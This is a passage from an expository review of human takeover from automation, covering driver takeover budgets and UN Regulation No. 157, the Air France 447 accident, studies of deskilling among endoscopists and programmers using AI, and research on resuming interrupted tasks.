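Across ten of the studies, they calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. They infer that the best buffer may be two to three times as long as the takeover time. This ratio has the same weakness as the recommended budgets, since researchers who had tested longer budgets would have reported a longer buffer. Separating the buffer from the takeover time is still useful because it shows that a budget equal to the takeover time would leave the driver no time to steer after taking hold of the wheel.

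A longer warning also has drawbacks. At 120 km/h, a car that gives ten seconds' notice of an obstacle has to detect it from about 330 metres away, and its sensors may raise more false alarms at that range. Drivers may also treat an early request as a false alarm if they look up and see nothing wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a warning time that adapts to the driver and the traffic. In one such system, a buffer of four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

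An adaptive system sets the time budget before it asks the driver to take over, so it has to predict how long that driver will need. Neural networks can predict this from a driver's posture, gaze and physiological signals, but it is hard to inspect how they reach their predictions. A system that predicts the average time well could still be wrong for slow drivers, who most need the extra time.

### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

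UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car at Level 3 on motorways and similar roads. The first version limited them to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation requires the car to issue a takeover request early enough for a safe transition and to keep driving while the driver responds, but it does not set a fixed time budget for every handback.

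If a handover is foreseeable, for example because the motorway ends, the car must signal the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop on its own before that point. If something unexpected happens, it must send the signal as soon as it detects the problem. The signal must become more insistent within four seconds.

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights, slows down and stops unless the driver takes over first. The manoeuvre may start no sooner than ten seconds after the request, except after a severe failure, when it may start immediately. The car should normally aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

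These numbers imply a minimum warning time for planned handbacks. A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop at 4 m/s². Unless it slows down during those ten seconds, it has to ask the driver to take over at least 520 metres, or about 19 seconds, before the end of the section it can drive. That is longer than any time budget recommended in the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues list, but shorter than the slowest response that Eriksson and Stanton recorded.

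The larger difference from most experiments is what happens when a driver responds late. In a simulator study with a seven-second budget, a driver who takes eight seconds hits the obstacle. Under the regulation, the car is slowing down or has already stopped if the driver takes 15 seconds. Stopping in a motorway lane is still dangerous because drivers behind may not expect it, but the driver's delay no longer leads straight to a crash. This is close to what Bainbridge recommended for processes that can shut themselves down.

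The regulation is less demanding about when a handback counts as complete. After a request, the car may hand over control once the driver is holding the wheel and the system has confirmed that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. The high-risk drivers in the Daimler simulator reached these two stages as fast as the low-risk drivers. Checking hands and eyes can rule out a driver who is asleep or still reading, but it cannot show whether the driver has noticed the car in the next lane.

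The regulation partly makes up for this while the car is driving itself. The car has to monitor whether the driver is available to take over, warn a driver who appears unavailable, and request a takeover if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds. A driver can count as available despite having looked at the road for only a second in the last minute.

### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car, three on public roads and two on test tracks. Simulators let researchers stage the same accident for every driver without risking injury, but they also remove the danger that would make a driver on the road hurry or look up from a phone. Zeeb and colleagues expected to find a limit on how long people would go without checking the road and found none, but their participants were in no danger and had been told to work on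 the side task.

In the meta-analysis, simulator realism made no significant difference to takeover time. This is mildly reassuring, but the most realistic category grouped the five real-car studies with 40 simulators on moving platforms, so the comparison is mainly between simulators. Zhang and colleagues expect the direction of the effects to carry over to real roads, but not the exact times. For example, a handheld phone should also delay drivers on a motorway, though perhaps not by 1.3 seconds.

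Liang and colleagues compare these results with a study of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers of automated cars. The manufacturers' mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and they calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. They take this as a sign that real cars and simulators can give very different results.

The gap probably has more to do with the drivers than with the cars. Manufacturers usually test cars under development with trained drivers whose job is to watch the road and be ready to intervene. A test driver who takes over in about a second is like a Level 2 driver, who is also supposed to be watching. That time is almost no guide to how quickly an owner would take over after reading a newspaper for half an hour, when they have not had to take over for weeks.

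## Air France 447: control returned without warning

Most of the driving experiments gave people at least a few seconds to take over. On 1 June 2009, two Air France copilots had to take over immediately when the autopilot of their Airbus A330 disconnected at night over the Atlantic. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

The French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders 23 months after the crash. The times and readings below come from the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The recorders show what the pilots did and said, but investigators had to infer what the pilots were thinking.

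### From cruise to stall in 46 seconds

Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot was steering, and the autothrust was controlling the engines. At around 2:02 UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right-hand seat was responsible for flying and had 2,936 flying hours. The copilot in the left-hand seat was monitoring the flight and had 6,547 hours.

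An A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, heated tubes that face into the airflow. Ice crystals probably entered the probes faster than the heaters could clear them, and the speed readings fell sharply and no longer matched. The automatic systems need consistent readings, so they disconnected.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust. The right-seat copilot takes control and raises the nose. |
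| 2:10:16 | The monitoring copilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display recovers. It shows 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the disconnection. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying copilot applies full thrust and raises the nose again. |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The warning stops within seconds, after sounding for 54 seconds. |
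| 2:14:28 | The recordings end, with the aircraft falling at nearly 11,000 feet a minute. |

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The copilot at the controls had raised it to 11 degrees within ten seconds of taking over, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. No airliner's engines can sustain such a climb at that altitude, so the aircraft gained height by losing speed.

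As a rough estimate, an aircraft that climbs *h* metres with thrust equal to drag slows from *v*₁ to *v*₂, where *v*₂² = *v*₁² − 2*gh* and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 240 metres per second, close to the speed of flight 447, a climb of 2,000 feet (610 metres) reduces the speed by 11 percent, to about 214 metres per second.

The monitoring copilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The flying copilot lowered the nose, though not enough to stop climbing, and by 2:10:49 the angle of attack was slightly below 5 degrees. The continuous stall warning began two seconds later. After the flying copilot raised the nose again, the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell with its nose still pointing up. Soon after the captain returned, the angle of attack was over 40 degrees. None of the three pilots said that the aircraft was stalling.

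### What the crew received at the handback

After the handback, the aircraft responded differently to the controls, whereas a driver who takes over from an automated car gets familiar steering. In normal operation, an A330's computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements and limit the angle of attack, so the pilot cannot stall the aircraft by pulling back too far. When the speed readings disagreed, the computers switched to alternate law, a set of control rules without this protection. Sideways movements of the stick now moved the control surfaces on the wings directly, while forward and backward movements worked much as before. The flying copilot made large side-to-side corrections while pulling back.

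The change also affected what the alarms meant. The stall warning sounded briefly within seconds of the handback, and the monitoring copilot asked what it was. BEA suggests the warning would have seemed irrelevant to him if he thought the normal protections were still working. He read out the change to alternate law a few seconds later, but that does not show that either copilot understood its consequences.

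The crew also received no explanation of the fault. The flight control computers had detected the kind of speed drop that occurs when several probes are blocked, but the cockpit's fault display listed only the results, such as the loss of the autothrust and the change in control law. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to worry about flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the handback and the continuous stall warning.

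The automation also handed over control in the middle of a speed adjustment, which the crew then had to finish. The autothrust had just reduced power to slow the aircraft slightly, and when it disconnected, the engines stayed locked at 84 percent of their reference speed, although level flight required 95 percent. The crew released the lock after 13 seconds, by which time the aircraft was already climbing steeply.

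The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires pilots to switch off the automatic systems and set known values for pitch and thrust, which keep the aircraft safe without a speed reading. Both copilots had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, but in a scenario just after take-off, with the normal control law and no alarms. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, so they had never had a chance to acquire that skill, which differs from losing it over months of disuse.

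The left-hand speed display was correct again 15 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The monitoring copilot had switched the right-hand display to another source to help his colleague, but that source was also wrong, and the switch prolonged the error. All three displays agreed more than three minutes before the crash. They later failed again, this time because the aircraft was stalling and the measured speeds were too low to be valid.

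### Out of the loop, startled or badly informed

The out-of-the-loop explanation fits the first seconds reasonably well. Events usually develop slowly in cruise, and the BEA notes that pilots concentrate less during this phase. The copilots had not noticed the change in speed and discovered the problem when the autopilot disconnected. They then had to work out the state of the aircraft while controlling it.

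But the pilots had been paying attention to the flight. In the preceding minutes they had turned to avoid bad weather, reduced speed and warned the cabin crew about turbulence. They had also discussed several times that the air was too warm for them to climb much. About 20 minutes before the handback, the recommended maximum altitude was 37,500 feet. The flying copilot later climbed above that level, failing to use a fact he had known, which would not be expected from a simple loss of awareness.

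BEA raises the possibility that the pilot carried out, perhaps half-consciously, the climb he had wanted to make earlier. If so, his mistake resembles that of the students in Kaber and Endsley's simulation, who kept thinking about future targets when the computer failed. No one can confirm this, because he never told his colleague what he was trying to do.

Startle is an abrupt, involuntary reaction to a sudden event. Surprise is broader and includes discovering that events do not match one's expectations, even if nothing loud or sudden has happened. BEA considers startle a good explanation for the size of the copilot's first nose-up movement, especially since he had little practice at altitude, but not a sufficient explanation for why he kept raising the nose. It suggests several possible reasons for that, including that he was fixated on the aircraft's rolling or too overloaded to make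 sense of the situation.

The training explanation has the best comparative evidence. BEA examined reports from 17 other events in which crews lost reliable speed readings under similar conditions. Those crews rarely used the unreliable airspeed procedure, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. That the Air France crew's failure to use the procedure was common suggests a problem with training or with the procedure itself. However, known events of this kind had not involved a large departure from the flight path, so failure to use the procedure does not by itself explain why this crew lost control and the others didn't.

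Poor coordination made the error harder to correct. The captain had left without clearly naming a deputy in front of both copilots, and the less experienced one was flying. An A330 pilot can't easily see how the other is moving his sidestick, particularly at night. The monitoring copilot asked for a descent but did not specify an altitude or pitch angle. At 2:11:37 he took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so.

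The captain's return to the cockpit was another handover. He had missed the first minute and a half, and the copilots told him only that they had lost control and tried everything. He had to diagnose the problem from the aircraft's fall and confusing instruments. The BEA thinks he would have needed to ask about the steps that had led to this situation, but the urgency prevented it.

The stall warning's design also contributed, though mostly late in the sequence. The warning depends on the angle of attack, which the computers treat as invalid when the measured speed falls below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the copilot who was flying lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by raising the nose again, which silenced it.

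This feedback discouraged the right action, but it cannot explain why the crew failed to respond during the first 54 seconds, when the warning was continuous. By the time the warning became intermittent, recovery was probably no longer possible. A better explanation for the first 54 seconds is that no visual sign confirmed the sound. The marker that normally shows the stall speed had disappeared, and the flight director, a pair of guiding bars on the main display, had reappeared with an instruction to climb slightly. The recorders did not store the position of these bars, so their influence on the flying copilot can only be inferred.

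The BEA supports a combination of these explanations and does not assign them percentages. Doing so from one accident would be a mistake, even with complete recordings. Suppose a clear message about the probes, practice at altitude and better coordination would each have been enough to prevent the accident. Each factor's share would then be 100 percent, and the three shares would add up to 300 percent. To estimate the effect of each factor, researchers need to compare crews who differ only in that factor.

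### Ten crews and a hidden fuel leak

Man4Gen, a European research project on the manual operation of highly automated airliners, gave crews the same unexpected events in flight simulators. *Improving pilot crew response to unexpected and challenging situations*, a summary from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, describes the original concern as pilots having to change quickly from automatic to manual flight. Slides from a meeting of the UN aviation agency, ICAO (2015), describe an experiment with a return to manual control in Boeing 747-400 and Airbus A320 simulators. Observers rated the crews' actions, communication and behaviour.

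The project's *Final report of research methods* (2015) covers two experiments and reports that crews varied greatly in how they understood the events, set priorities and acted. The project also developed a problem-solving strategy for ambiguous situations. Mohrmann and Field evaluated it with 14 crews in *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (2017).

*Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures in Highly Automated Fourth* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014), a study that ran alongside Man4Gen, shows how much such variation can matter. Twenty active A330 pilots, in ten crews, flew a simulated flight from Europe to the Caribbean. The automatic fuel management failed, so the crews had to manage the fuel themselves. The failure also disguised a leak of 1.5 kilograms a second (5.4 tonnes an hour). The autopilot kept working throughout.

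Each session lasted 50 to 75 minutes and ended when the crew settled on a plan to divert to another airport. The researchers then calculated the rest of the flight from that plan. The best and worst results in the table do not necessarily come from the same two crews.

| Measure | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel left on landing | 4,470 kg | −500 kg |
| Share of the fuel that could leak which did leak | 41% | 94% |
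| Fuel burned per nautical mile | 7.56 kg | 13.74 kg |
| Distance flown beyond the shortest possible diversion | 6% | 49% |

A negative amount means that the crew's plan would have used more fuel than the aircraft had. All the pilots were qualified on the A330 and faced the same faults, yet one crew would have run out of fuel while another landed with more than four tonnes left. The crews' workload was low overall, and they had far more time than the crew of flight 447. A hidden cause can therefore make a handback difficult even when pilots are not very startled and have no trouble flying manually.

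Mohrmann and colleagues observed that weaker crews waited for more warnings or expected the faulty automation to keep helping them. Some followed checklists without asking whether these fitted the fault, and the resulting changes to the aircraft's configuration made the leak harder to find. Better crews understood how the fuel system worked and checked each other's actions. Pilots' answers to a questionnaire about their attitude to automation did not predict their results.

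The researchers conclude that poor awareness of the automation directly caused worse decisions, but their method can only suggest causes, not test them. They ranked ten crews by performance and looked for differences in behaviour between neighbouring ranks. They did classify the behaviour before they looked at the performance figures, which reduced the risk of judging a crew by its result.

*Solving the Brittleness Problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) attributes limits on further safety gains to a growing distance between crews and increasingly complex aircraft. The fuel experiment is consistent with that view, but no group managed the fuel by hand from the start, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the automation.

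A closer test of the explanations for flight 447 would give every crew the same airspeed failure in a simulator. Before the failure, half the crews would fly by hand and half would use the autopilot. Some crews in each half would receive a message naming the blocked probes. This would separate the effect of not actively controlling the aircraft beforehand from the effect of not knowing the cause of the failure. The test would probably still underestimate startle, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

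## Endoscopists and programmers without their AI: loss of skill over time

If a message had named the blocked probes, the crew of flight 447 would have known what had failed, but they would still have lacked practice in hand-flying at high altitude. Part of the transition cost can build up over months or years before a handback, and a briefing at the moment of handback can't remove it.

A programmer who takes over faulty code may be unable to find the error for several reasons. She may not know what changed in the code that morning, which is lost situation awareness. She may have debugged well two years ago but become rusty since a tool took over that work, which is lost skill, or deskilling. Or she may never have learned to debug, because the tool was already there when she started. Her employer would see the same failure in each case, but the remedies differ.

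### What airline pilots keep and what they forget

Skills also fade at different rates. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental work, such as remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

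In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether the same split appears in pilots who fly regularly but leave most of the work to automation. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to practise, but only two also switched off the flight director's guiding bars. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

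The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty. With both the autopilot and the flight director off, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses during the arrival and missed five of 48 altitudes by more than 300 feet. They had more trouble navigating without the flight computer.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
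| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Locating the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Almost all the pilots could still operate the beacon equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out their position and decide what came next, tasks the flight computer normally does for them.

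The experimenters also blocked the system that measures airspeed, a failure much like the one on flight 447. All but one of the pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots solved the problem after at most two stall warnings, while the other half had between four and 13. Pilots who had practised handling confusing instrument faults in their airline's regular training did no better, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

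About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they don't. But people may also navigate worse on a day when their minds wander.

The experiment tested each pilot once and had no comparison group that regularly navigated by beacon, so it shows weak performance, from which a loss of skill can only be inferred. That inference is reasonable for navigation, because all 16 pilots said they had once had considerable training in it, but weaker for instrument faults, because three did not report such training.

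### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known measurement of skill before and after AI comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen in real time. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

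Four Polish centres introduced such a system in November and December 2021, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether it was used. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. It excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when staff were getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

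Before they began using AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent) when working without it. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex changed the result only slightly.

The study gives each centre's earlier and combined figures, from which the later rates follow by subtraction.

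| Centre | Detection without AI, before | Detection without AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |

Detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be about 4.5 points, which is not statistically significant in a simple test (p ≈ 0.085). Centre 3 also started with by far the highest rate. Three unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever happens in between, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the decline.

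A before-and-after comparison also picks up anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Endoscopists with more patients may have spent less time on each one, but the study has no data on how long they looked. The new patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. Knowing why they were examined might have helped to settle this, but the reason was unknown for 37 percent of these patients.

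In the second period, examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below the 28.4 percent that the same endoscopists had achieved before they had AI. Yet a meta-analysis that the study cites found that AI raised detection by about eight points across 20 randomised trials. The data fit two explanations: either the endoscopists had lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it, or something else lowered detection in all examinations after AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first, and suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group have already got used to having it.

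It is also unclear how much the decline would matter to patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

### Later studies that found no decline

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treated it as an early signal. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for the effect and did not find it.

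Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single Japanese centre for three years, where half the examination rooms had AI. In the rooms without it, endoscopists who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who had started with low rates did not change significantly. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 examinations, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors can improve through ordinary experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

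*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 endoscopists in Norway who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The study measured the percentage of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
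|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's odds of finding a polyp changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced group, the odds after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding Polish figure was 0.69, so the Norwegian result makes a loss that large unlikely for these six people, but a smaller one is still possible. The result for the less experienced group is weaker than the total suggests, because three of its seven members performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

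Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish endoscopists alternated between working with and without AI during the same weeks, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If so, any harm might fade once the AI is gone. However, the Japanese centre also ran rooms with and without AI side by side and found no decline, so timing can't fully explain the disagreement.

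Two other differences seem at least as important. AI did not measurably help the experienced Norwegian endoscopists while they had it, so they may never have relied on it, which would make a loss of skill unlikely. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, while the Polish one counted adenomas of every size. If doctors became less careful about the smallest growths, a decline could appear in the Polish results but not in the Norwegian ones.

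A better test would include control centres that never receive AI, to reveal any change in patients or workload. American researchers compared 42 veterans' facilities that received AI with 97 that did not, as GI & Hepatology News reported in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent where AI was available and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent elsewhere. But the study did not test the first group without AI afterwards, and its first author, Jason Dominitz, still counts deskilling among the open questions.

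If the Polish decline is real, the doctors may have searched less thoroughly rather than lost skill in the usual sense. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A habit of looking less carefully could persist when the AI is off.

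### Programmers who never learned the library

Unlike the endoscopists, who already had the skill that the AI might have weakened, the participants in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) were still acquiring one. They were 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python at least weekly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio and were randomly assigned to work either by hand or with an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. They then took a quiz without AI.

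According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the experiment, engineers who used the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who worked by hand (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

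The experimenters watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the engineers by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Engineers | Mean quiz score | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then gradually left all the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
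| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The engineers who asked for explanations learned about as much as those who worked without AI. Those who left the debugging to the assistant were the slowest and scored lowest. The engineers who worked without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suggests that solving these taught them to debug.

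The random assignment supports the overall 17-point difference but not the ranking of the six approaches, because the engineers chose how to use the assistant and the groups had between two and seven members. Stronger programmers may ask better questions and would probably have scored well anyway. The engineers also took the quiz straight after the task, so it is unknown whether the gap would grow or disappear over months of work with Trio.

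None of these engineers lost a skill, because none had known Trio beforehand. The result differs from the Polish one, although people in both studies did worse without their AI. It is closer to the result for the life-support students who missed practice because their aid did the repairs.

### Which remedy fits which loss

A person who has lost track of the situation needs information and time to take it in. A good display, a summary of what the automation has done, or a few minutes of looking around can help. Someone who still cannot do the task after a full briefing has a different problem that a longer briefing is unlikely to solve.

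Lost skills call for practice. Research on pilots suggests that well-learned hand-eye skills need it only occasionally, while mental skills need it more often. Casner and colleagues suggest practicing mental skills during ordinary flights, in recurrent training or on computer-based simulators. They also propose that pilots follow the automation's work more actively, but doubt whether people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

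Practice may also fail if it gives no feedback. After AI was introduced, the Polish endoscopists still did almost half of their examinations without it, far more manual work than the short period in every shift that Bainbridge suggested, yet their detection rate fell. If the cause was less careful searching, more practice would not necessarily have corrected it, because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Regularly telling doctors their detection rates without AI might work better, though this is untested. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

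A refresher course does little for people who never learned the skill. They need to do the work themselves at first, or to use the AI in a way that makes them understand its output. The reassuring result for pilots' hand-eye skills depends on pilots having learned those skills first. Casner and colleagues warn that the result may no longer hold if airlines reduce basic training in manual flying. A pilot with less of that training could log thousands of hours and still have no manual skill for a refresher to restore.

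## Programmers resuming interrupted work: a task that waits

A programmer who stops for twenty minutes to answer a colleague's question loses no skill in that time, and her code stays as she left it. She still has to work out what she was doing and what she meant to do next. Research on interruptions therefore measures that cost almost in isolation, although the programmer is resuming her own work rather than taking over from a machine.

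### How an unfinished intention fades

Older theories of problem solving treated a person's goals like a stack of papers, in which removing the top sheet always exposes the one below. Someone who finished a phone call would then be back at the interrupted task at once, with nothing forgotten. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that goals are ordinary memories that fade and compete with one another. A goal here is any intention to do something, such as renaming a function or calling a customer back. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active one directs what the person does:

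activation = ln(*n*/√*T*)

In this formula, *n* is how often the person has called the goal to mind and *T* is the number of seconds since they formed it. Suppose someone rehearses a new goal ten times in the first second, which gives it an activation of 2.30. If they then stop, it falls to 1.61 after four seconds, 0.92 after 16 and 0.22 after 64. Every fourfold increase in time lowers activation by the same amount, so a goal fades quickly at first and then more slowly. The formula is a simplification for periods of up to a few tens of seconds.

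Meanwhile, the interruption brings its own goals, which are newer and therefore more active. The old goal can become more active than these only if the person returns to something they associate with it, such as an error message. That association forms while the person has both the goal and the message in mind, so the cue has to be there before the break as well as after it. People can protect a goal by rehearsing it before they leave and by finding the right cue when they come back. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends this account to how people remember to do something later.

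### What an interruption of a few seconds costs

Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, measured the resumption lag, the delay before a person's first action on returning to an interrupted task. The 96 students in the study planned missions for simulated tanks, choosing targets and allotting fuel and munitions. Every few minutes the computer switched them to classifying radar contacts for 30 to 45 seconds. Their resumption lag averaged 3.8 seconds, twice the 1.9 seconds that normally passed between two actions. The software moved the cursor to a corner and deactivated the student's window, so the lag may be longer than on an ordinary computer, which does neither.

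Recovery continues after the first action, just as a driver's recovery continues past the takeover time. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, sampled more than 13,000 interruptions and found that people kept getting faster over their first ten responses, which took about 15 seconds.

If goals fade, a longer interruption should cause a longer lag, but early experiments often found no such effect. In one pair of experiments, neither a 30-second interruption nor one of almost three minutes harmed performance. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, suggest two reasons. One is that many researchers had measured performance on the whole task, which hides a delay of a second, as the ten-minute averages in the Navy's experiments would. The other is that most of the fading happens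 in the first 30 seconds.

Monk and colleagues therefore used interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and the computer repeatedly switched them to following a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. A logarithmic curve fitted the average lags closely:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189.4 × ln(seconds of interruption)

This gives lags of 1.24 seconds after a three-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58. Monk and colleagues conclude that the lag begins to level off after interruptions of about 15 to 25 seconds. But a logarithmic curve never quite levels off, and they base their conclusion partly on finding no significant difference between 38 and 58 seconds in only 11 students. The early rise is better established. In *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) also found that people moving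 coloured discs between pegs to solve a puzzle took longer to resume after 18 seconds away than after six.

What people do during the interruption also matters. In their last experiment, Monk and colleagues gave 36 students interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds and varied what filled them.

| During the interruption | Mean resumption lag | Added lag per extra second away |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.32 s | 11 ms |
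| Following a symbol with the mouse | 1.61 s | 13 ms |
| Comparing each spoken letter with the one before | 1.79 s | 39 ms |

The letter task left students little chance to rehearse what they had been doing, and they made the most errors when they resumed after it. Monk and colleagues see this as evidence that rehearsal slows forgetting. The letter task may also have given the students competing material to remember, and the researchers accept that such interference plays a large part in forgetting. Under either explanation, a person who spends the break on something demanding will probably resume more slowly than one who spends it waiting.

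### A few seconds of warning

*Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) tested whether people use the moment they have before an interruption, such as the time to finish a thought while a phone rings. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned the tank missions while thinking aloud. Eight saw a warning eight seconds before each interruption, and their mouse and keyboard were frozen during that time. The other nine had no warning.

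Participants who received a warning prepared before or during an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for those who received none, though nobody had told either group to prepare. They talked more about what to do next than about what they had just done. One planned to cut a tank's munitions to get it below its weight limit "when I come back". Almost four-fifths of these remarks concerned something visible on the screen, which fits the idea that people tie their intentions to cues.

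In the first 20-minute session, the warning shortened the resumption lag by about four seconds, half the length of the warning. By the second session the advantage was no longer significant, because the people without a warning had learned to resume faster. With 17 participants, the study could have missed a small advantage. Still, the result suggests that a warning helps most when people are new to this kind of interruption, and someone who is rarely interrupted may stay new to it for a long time.

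The 2004 experiments used warnings of two, four, six or eight seconds. Half of the students could see the tank task during the warning, while the others saw a blank screen. Seeing the task made no difference to the later resumption lag when the warning lasted two or four seconds. It shortened the lag with a six-second warning, though the effect just missed significance (p = 0.056), and with an eight-second warning the effect was significant (p < 0.03).

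The evidence is thin for Altmann and Trafton's suggestion that people may need six to eight seconds to find and memorise a cue. The benefit of seeing the task did not differ significantly between the four experiments, and students who could see it did not resume any faster after longer warnings. The two groups grew further apart because students with a blank screen resumed more slowly. Every student also had some warning, so the experiments cannot show whether two seconds is better than none.

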